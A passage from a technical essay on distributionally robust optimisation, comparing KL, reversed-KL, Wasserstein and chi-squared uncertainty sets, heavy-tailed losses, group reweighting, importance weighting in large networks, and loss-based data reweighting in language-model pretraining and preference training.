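| Average loss | 75.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Worst-case weights | 12.5% | 68.8% | 18.6% |
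| Best-case weights | 96.6% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Two-level tilt | 45.2% | 0.1% | 54.7% |
| Discard the highest loss, then worst-case weights | 40.2% | 0% | 59.8% |

The two-level tilt requires the examples to be sorted into groups. Class labels are enough if the neglected group is a class, but they wouldn't separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. The method also relies on most labels in each group being correct, because best-case weights favour the examples the model already fits best.

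The approach in the last row needs no groups. Zhai and co-authors use it in their 2021 paper on distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO). Wu and colleagues cite that paper as work on how sensitive robust optimisation is to outliers. The user has to choose how much to discard. In the example, discarding one loss removes the wrong label, but discarding three also removes both rare examples. Trimming also assumes that wrong labels have higher losses than rare valid examples. The hypothetical waterbirds on land, 70 mislabelled and 56 real, all have a loss of 3.00, so trimming can't separate them. Discarding 70 at random would remove about 31 real ones and leave about 31 wrong labels.

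Knowing who labelled each example can also help. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. Applying best-case weights to whole annotators instead of single images gave 82.5% accuracy, as high as removing the 80 random annotators by hand. In preference data, however, an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority can have as high an average loss as one who answers at random. Asking some questions twice could help distinguish them, because the sincere annotator should usually give the same answer both times.

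When labels are factual, high losses can be used to choose which examples to check. In the hypothetical Waterbirds case, a person could find the wrong labels by looking at 126 photographs. After correcting them, worst-case weighting would upweight only the real waterbirds.

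## What exponential reweighting cannot protect against

Even with correct labels, no KL radius can protect a group that is missing from the training data, because the adversary can only reweight existing examples. If the Waterbirds dataset had no photographs of waterbirds on land, raising the radius would only shift weight to the hardest photographs it did have, such as those of landbirds on water.

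### Allowing probability outside the data

Reversing the divergence lifts this restriction. The limit becomes D(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, where D(P‖Q) = (1/n) Σ log(1/(n q_i)). If the adversary can still use only the training examples, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

l_i + λ/(n q_i) − c = 0

where c is the multiplier for the weights summing to one. The worst-case weights are therefore proportional to 1/(c − l_i), with c above the largest loss. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a radius of 0.439, c is about 3.32. The weights are about 0.07, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.68, for an expected loss of 2.45. The exponential weights gave 2.49 at the same radius, so on the observed examples the direction makes little difference.

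The difference appears when the modeller allows outcomes outside the data. If the adversary puts a share π of the probability on an unseen outcome and scales down the rest by the same factor, D(P‖Q) is −log(1 − π). A radius of 0.1 therefore allows up to 9.5% of the probability on the unseen outcome, and a radius of 0.439 allows up to 35.5%. Allowing an unseen outcome with a loss of 10 raises the worst expected loss for the four-example model from 2.45 to 4.57.

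But the modeller has to supply the largest possible loss, here 10. If unseen losses can be arbitrarily large, as with cross-entropy when nothing limits the model's confidence, the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every positive radius. Using the reversed ball also requires a list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for photographs or text.

The reversed direction has a strong statistical justification. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider every method that estimates a decision's expected loss from independent samples. They require the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the estimate to shrink at least as fast as exp(−rn), where n is the number of samples. With r = 0.01 and 1,000 samples, exp(−rn) is about 0.00005. The least pessimistic method that meets this requirement takes the worst expected loss over the distributions Q with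 D(P‖Q) ≤ r. The reason is that, by large-deviations theory, n samples from Q look like P with probability roughly exp(−n D(P‖Q)).

The theorem is narrower than the general endorsement of KL balls it is sometimes taken to be. It uses the divergence with the empirical distribution as the first argument, whereas exponential weights arise when the empirical distribution is the second. It also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the samples, so it covers sampling error but not a change in the population.

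### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can turn a training example into a new one. If changing a photograph's background counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary change the background of 5% of the photographs. That would create photographs of waterbirds on land even if the training set had none.

The protection depends on how the distance between pictures is measured. If it is measured pixel by pixel, changing the background moves a picture far from the original, and a small radius allows only slight changes to existing pictures. To protect against new backgrounds, the modeller has to know that backgrounds might change and design a distance under which such a change is small. This requires a lot of prior knowledge, but still less than having the missing photographs would provide.

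Wasserstein balls can also exaggerate rare events that are in the data. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from electricity planning, in which demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 35%, 34%, 30% and 1%. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.15, the adversary moves 7.5 percentage points of probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. The distance moved is 2, so this uses the whole radius (0.075 × 2 = 0.15). The extreme event becomes 8.5 times as likely, and the planner builds three times as much extra capacity.

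Their remedy is to limit a mixture of the two measures:

(1 − β) × (Wasserstein distance) + β × D(Q‖P)

With β = 0.97, Shen and colleagues report that the extreme event's probability rises to 4.79% instead of 8.5%. Their numbers don't support the claim that all other settings stayed the same, because the distribution they print has a mixed distance of about 0.04 from the data, well short of the 0.15 radius. At 0.15, the same mixture would raise the extreme event's probability to about 10%, which is worse than with the Wasserstein ball alone. The example may use their separate procedure for calibrating the radius, but then the improvement comes from the smaller radius.

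Adding the KL term also brings back the original restriction. Shen and colleagues prove that, for any positive β, every distribution in their mixed set puts all its probability on the observed outcomes. The Wasserstein term still affects which reweightings incur a small penalty, but it can no longer introduce unobserved outcomes.

### Losses with a heavy tail

A short calculation shows why a heavy right tail in the population's losses makes Hu and Hong's worst case infinite at every positive radius. Let p_R be the probability that the loss exceeds R. The adversary keeps a share 1 − ε of the original distribution and spreads the remaining ε over cases with losses above R. Because KL divergence is convex, this costs at most ε log(1/p_R), so

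ε = ρ / log(1/p_R)

stays within the radius. These cases contribute at least εR to the expected loss.

If the tail is exponential, p_R = exp(−R), this contribution is ρ for every R, so going further into the tail does not increase it. If the tail follows a power law, for example p_R = 1/R³, the contribution is ρR/(3 log R), which grows without limit as R increases. The KL penalty is too small for rare events because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. For an event a million times rarer, the penalty per unit of probability is only 13.8 higher, however much larger the loss is.

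Heavy-tailed losses can arise from ordinary-looking data. If prediction errors have exponential tails, their squares have heavy tails, so the worst-case expected squared error is infinite. Normally distributed errors have tails just light enough to keep it finite.

A finite training set hides the problem, but its worst-case loss then depends on the sample size, n. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and the power-law example, in which every loss is at least 1 and the average is 1.5. It gives the expected loss when the adversary shifts as much weight as it can to the example with the largest loss, which is set to the level that one example in n exceeds. The true worst case in each sample is at least this high.

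| Sample size | Largest loss | Weight on that example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7% | 1.8 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.2% | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.7% | 8.3 |

As the training set grows, the average loss settles near 1.5, but the robust loss keeps rising. A modeller with 1,000 examples would see nothing wrong. A robust loss that rises whenever the training set grows, with the model and the radius held fixed, is a sign of the problem.

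Hu and Hong show that the same weakness affects any distance that must be small whenever the KL divergence is small. Total variation and the Hellinger distance are two examples.

The chi-squared divergence is not. It is the average of (n q_i − 1)², and limiting it to ρ′ keeps the worst expected loss at or below

m + s√ρ′

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the losses. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and needs only a finite variance. In the power-law example, s is 0.87, so at ρ′ = 0.2 the worst case is at most 1.89 for any amount of data. (For mild reweighting, a chi-squared radius of 0.2 roughly matches a KL radius of 0.1.)

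Unless the radius is large enough to drop some examples entirely, the chi-squared weights are a straight line in the loss:

n q_i = 1 + √ρ′ (l_i − m)/s

For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and ρ′ = 0.2, this gives the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mild reweighting used at the start to introduce the adversary. These weights are the worst case in a chi-squared ball, though they fall just short of the worst case in a KL ball.

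A drawback of using chi-squared divergence instead of KL is that concentrating weight requires a much larger radius. Putting all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land requires a KL radius of 4.45 but a chi-squared radius of 84.6. The chi-squared worst case is also infinite if the variance of the loss is infinite.

Hu and Hong also suggest keeping the KL ball but adding upper and lower limits on each relative weight. If no case can get more than ten times its original weight, the worst-case average loss in the power-law example is at most 3.23, the average of the worst 10% of losses. This bound only requires the losses to have a finite mean. Gladin and colleagues cap the exponential to stabilise small-batch training, which has the same effect.

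### The classifier with the fewest errors stays the best

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which corresponds to a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. With this loss the adversary has only one useful move, which is to raise the total weight of the mistakes. The mistakes then behave like a group whose share of the data grows, so the earlier formula for a growing group also gives the worst-case error rate. At a radius of 0.1:

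| Ordinary error rate | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% |
| 2% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 25.7% |

The worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it, so the minimax problem selects the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate. Hu and Hong proved for KL balls that a decision which minimises the probability of a bad event also minimises its worst-case probability. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the result for classification and the wider family of divergences that includes KL. They point out that choosing training settings by the worst-case error rate therefore gives the settings that minimise the ordinary one. The only exception is when the radius is so large that several classifiers reach a worst-case error rate of 100% and tie.

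Classifiers are trained on a smooth loss because the error rate has no useful gradient. With a smooth loss, the robust and ordinary solutions do differ, but their decisions are often the same. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the robust classifier makes the same decisions as the ordinary one wherever the worst-case distribution puts any probability. Their theorem covers the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses, among others.

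The penalised KL form with logistic loss shows what changes instead. Minimising it is the same as minimising the average of exp(l/λ), and an unrestricted model can do this separately for each input. Suppose that 70% of the labels at some input are positive, and let f be the model's log-odds. The model minimises

0.7 (1 + exp(−f))^(1/λ) + 0.3 (1 + exp(f))^(1/λ)

and setting the derivative to zero gives

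f = log(0.7/0.3) · λ/(1 + λ)

Average-loss training gives a log-odds of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, a probability of 70%. At temperature λ = 1, the robust model halves the log-odds, giving a probability of 60%. As λ approaches zero, the probability approaches 50% but stays above it. So for an unrestricted model, worst-case weighting shrinks every log-odds by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing its decisions.

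This matters for KLDPO because the DPO loss is also logistic. With unlimited data, an unrestricted policy and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the robust solution is the same as that of ordinary DPO with β multiplied by 1 + 1/λ. Under these conditions, the GPT-2 emotion experiment's settings of β = 0.1 and λ = 1 would be equivalent to DPO with β = 0.2. For the LLaMA models, with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.005, the equivalent β would be about 2. Real training uses small batches, limited data and a few passes, so it won't match this exactly, but the result makes the missing comparison with DPO at a larger β look much more important.

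Restricted models are different because they have to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. For restricted models with a single real-valued output, Hu and colleagues show that any solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of an average-loss problem with a steeper loss, one that grows faster for large errors. In the KL case, the steeper loss is proportional to exp(l/λ). They conclude that robust training still targets the classifier that is best on the training distribution, only with more sensitivity to outliers. This is slightly overstated, because a steeper loss can make a linear classifier give up some accuracy on a common group to avoid extreme losses in a rare one. Sometimes the modeller wants that trade-off, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it will lower the error rate after a shift.

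### Reweighting groups instead of examples

The equivalence no longer holds when the adversary can only reweight whole groups. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%. One classifier is very good on A and poor on B, and another is equally good on both. At a radius of 0.1, this adversary can raise B's share to 25.7%.

| Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Ordinary error rate | Worst case over examples | Worst case over groups |
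|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 4% | 15.4% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 17.3% | 5% |

The classifier in the first row makes fewer mistakes in total, so reweighting examples favours it. When the adversary reweights groups instead, it has to raise the weight of a group's correctly classified examples along with its mistakes. The result then depends on how the mistakes are spread across the groups, which favours the other classifier.

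The exponential weights also apply to groups, with each group's average loss replacing the per-example loss and its share of the data as the starting probability. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, at a KL radius of 0.5. They used the classes as groups on all eight, and also used sub-categories of the classes on four. The table shows test error rates, with the worst case taken over reweightings of the groups. Each cell lists the results for average-loss training, reweighted examples and reweighted groups, in that order.

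| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error rate (%) | Worst case over groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| Letter, classes | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
| Letter, sub-categories | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2 | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0 |
| MNIST, sub-categories | 13.3 / 13.7 / 17.3 | 22.6 / 23.2 / 19.9 |

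Compared with average-loss training, reweighting groups lowered the worst case in 11 of 12 comparisons, while reweighting individual examples raised it in nine, a poor result for a method meant to provide robustness. But reweighting groups could greatly increase the ordinary error rate, which nearly doubled on the letter data with sub-categories.

The test favours the group method because it uses the same groups and radius for evaluation as for training. It doesn't measure performance when the population changes in ways nobody specified in advance, which is what the KL ball over examples was meant to handle. That ball covers every subset, which for error rates amounts to covering none in particular, while the group method covers only the groups that someone has named.

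### Networks that fit every example

All of these weights act through the training losses, and a large network can drive every training loss close to zero. Even the worst-case reweighting then gives an expected loss close to zero, so there is almost nothing left to improve in the robust objective. The model can still fail on new data, as the Waterbirds network did under its weak default penalty.

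A small example suggests that, when many solutions fit the data, the weights have little effect on which one training finds. Suppose a logistic classifier with log-odds θx + b is trained on one negative example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = 1, and the positive example has 256 times the weight of the negative one. For a given slope θ, the best b is about log(256)/2, or 2.77, so the decision boundary is near −2.77/θ.

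| Slope θ | Boundary with a weight ratio of 256 | Boundary with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.57 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.06 | 0 |

The loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so training never stops increasing θ and the boundary drifts back to the middle. For a large margin m, the loss is roughly exp(−m), so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. This shift matters when the margins are around 10 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

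The same argument applies to worst-case weights in any linear classifier that separates its training data. The robust loss lies between the average loss and the largest loss, and the average is at least 1/n of the largest. So at any radius or temperature, the logarithm of the robust loss is within log n of the logarithm of the largest loss. For the 4,795 Waterbirds images, log n is 8.5. As the parameters grow, the margins grow without limit while this gap stays within log n. Eventually only the smallest margin matters, and every radius leads to the same boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

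Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in real networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 fixed class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. The same thing happened with a BERT language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases.

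On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly favours the weighted models, because each of their labels was a majority vote over nine random starts, which removes some of the noise. Even so, varying the weight ratio over a 65,536-fold range made surprisingly little difference to the labels.

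A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect of the weights, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The toy classifier shows why the penalty helps. It stops the slope from growing, so the boundary stays where the weights put it. But the boundary's position then depends as much on the strength of the penalty as on the weights. Byrd and Lipton reasonably ask why a practitioner should have to tune a penalty to get the intended weighting. Stopping training early has the same drawback. In their ten-class test, weighting at first helped to correct for a change in class proportions, but the benefit faded as training went on.

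Later theory supports these findings. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains them through margins and the tendency of gradient descent to converge to certain solutions. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai et al., 2022) covers methods that change the example weights during training, including worst-case weighting. It proves that for very wide networks, if the example weights converge to positive values, the trained model is close to the one from average-loss training.

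If a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error ends up fitting every example exactly, the weights on the examples don't affect its final parameters. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change that combination, but not the set of parameters that such steps can reach from a given start, and only one point in that set fits every example exactly. Zhai and co-authors add that a small regularisation penalty doesn't help if it still lets the model fit the training data almost perfectly.

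This agrees with the Waterbirds results, where training on the worst group worked well under a much stronger penalty. In 2020, Sagawa and co-authors found that in networks large enough to fit all the training data, giving the minority more weight fails, but discarding part of the majority works. This makes sense in terms of margins, because changing an example's weight leaves the widest-margin boundary where it is, while removing the example can move it.

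### Language models that see their data once

Language-model pretraining mostly avoids this problem. A typical run sees each text about once, and the loss can't approach zero because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Preference training often doesn't come close to fitting its data either. With β = 0.01, an unscaled margin of 10 still leaves a DPO loss of 0.644, slightly below the starting value of 0.693. The loss weights should therefore keep their influence to the end of training, and recent experiments suggest that they do.

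Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, weight each text in a batch by its current loss. Their best method, LinUpper, rescales the losses to lie between −1 and 1, treats everything above the midpoint as equal, and applies exponential weights to the result. It starts with nearly uniform weights and lowers the temperature during training. For a model with about 300 million parameters trained on seven kinds of text, the losses per token on held-out data were:

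| Text source | Uniform weights | LinUpper |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | 4.15 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| arXiv papers | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | 1.72 |

The sources with the highest losses improve and the one with the lowest gets worse, as expected from a robust objective. At larger scales, Sow and colleagues report only benchmark accuracy, averaged over 19 tasks. Accuracy rose from 46.56% to 47.55% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, and from 49.79% to 51.14% for one with 7 billion parameters trained on 175 billion tokens. The gains were uneven, with the smaller model improving on 11 tasks and the larger on 14.

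These weights are much milder than a typical KL ball would allow. The convergence theorem that motivates the method requires that no text gets more than twice its uniform weight, which limits the KL divergence to at most log 2, or 0.693. Sow and colleagues present this cap as a safeguard against overfitting outliers, which they consider a weakness of methods based on distributionally robust optimisation. Under the cap, a group with 1.2% of the data can get at most 2.4% of the weight, so the method can speed up learning but can't do much for a small minority. The theorem also assumes that one set of parameters minimises the loss on every text, which isn't true of natural language.

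The cap isn't enough without the exponential smoothing. On its own, it leads to best weights under the theorem that put double weight on the half of the batch with the highest losses and none on the rest. This is conditional value-at-risk at a level of 0.5, which Sow and colleagues say performs poorly in practice. An older method, described in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), scores texts by self-influence, which is closely related to the size of their gradients. It first favours texts with high scores, which tend to mark new information, and later gives those texts less weight because high scores in a well-trained model often mark noise.

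Other evidence points away from worst-case weighting. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general text as mathematics, and changed only how much each type counted in the loss. Doubling the weight of mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67% to 38.59%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40% to 32.27%.

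Their automatic method, LARE, sets each domain's weight in proportion to 1/√loss, so it gives *less* weight to domains with high losses. It settled on weighting mathematics about 2.4 times as heavily as general text, which implies that the loss on general text was nearly six times as high. Exponential worst-case weights would have favoured general text at any temperature. On a mixture that also included code, with 240 billion tokens, LARE beat equal weighting on all five benchmarks:

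| Benchmark | Equal weights | LARE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 34.13 | 34.96 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 29.72 | 46.78 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 15.80 | 24.80 |
| HumanEval (code) | 17.68 | 24.39 |
| MBPP (code) | 9.80 | 15.40 |

Although each figure comes from a single run, gains of 9 and 17 points in mathematics are probably too large to be due to chance. But four of the five benchmarks test the two domains that LARE favoured, so the results don't show that low-loss domains should always get more weight.

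Raw losses are an imperfect guide to what a model is bad at. General text has a high loss partly because it is unpredictable, which extra weight cannot change. Mathematical text can have a low loss even when the model gets most of the problems wrong. Exponential reweighting depends only on the losses, so it gives the general text more weight. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss would be a better guide, but the lowest achievable loss is unknown and would have to be estimated with another model.

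Direct tests of KL-based weights in pretraining are still scarce. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) applies a KL penalty to the weights of whole domains while continuing to train Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a language model cut down from a larger one. The comparison is clean because it changes only the rule that updates the domain weights in an existing training method. But the paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and it measures average accuracy across tasks, which could rise even if the worst-performing domain did not improve.
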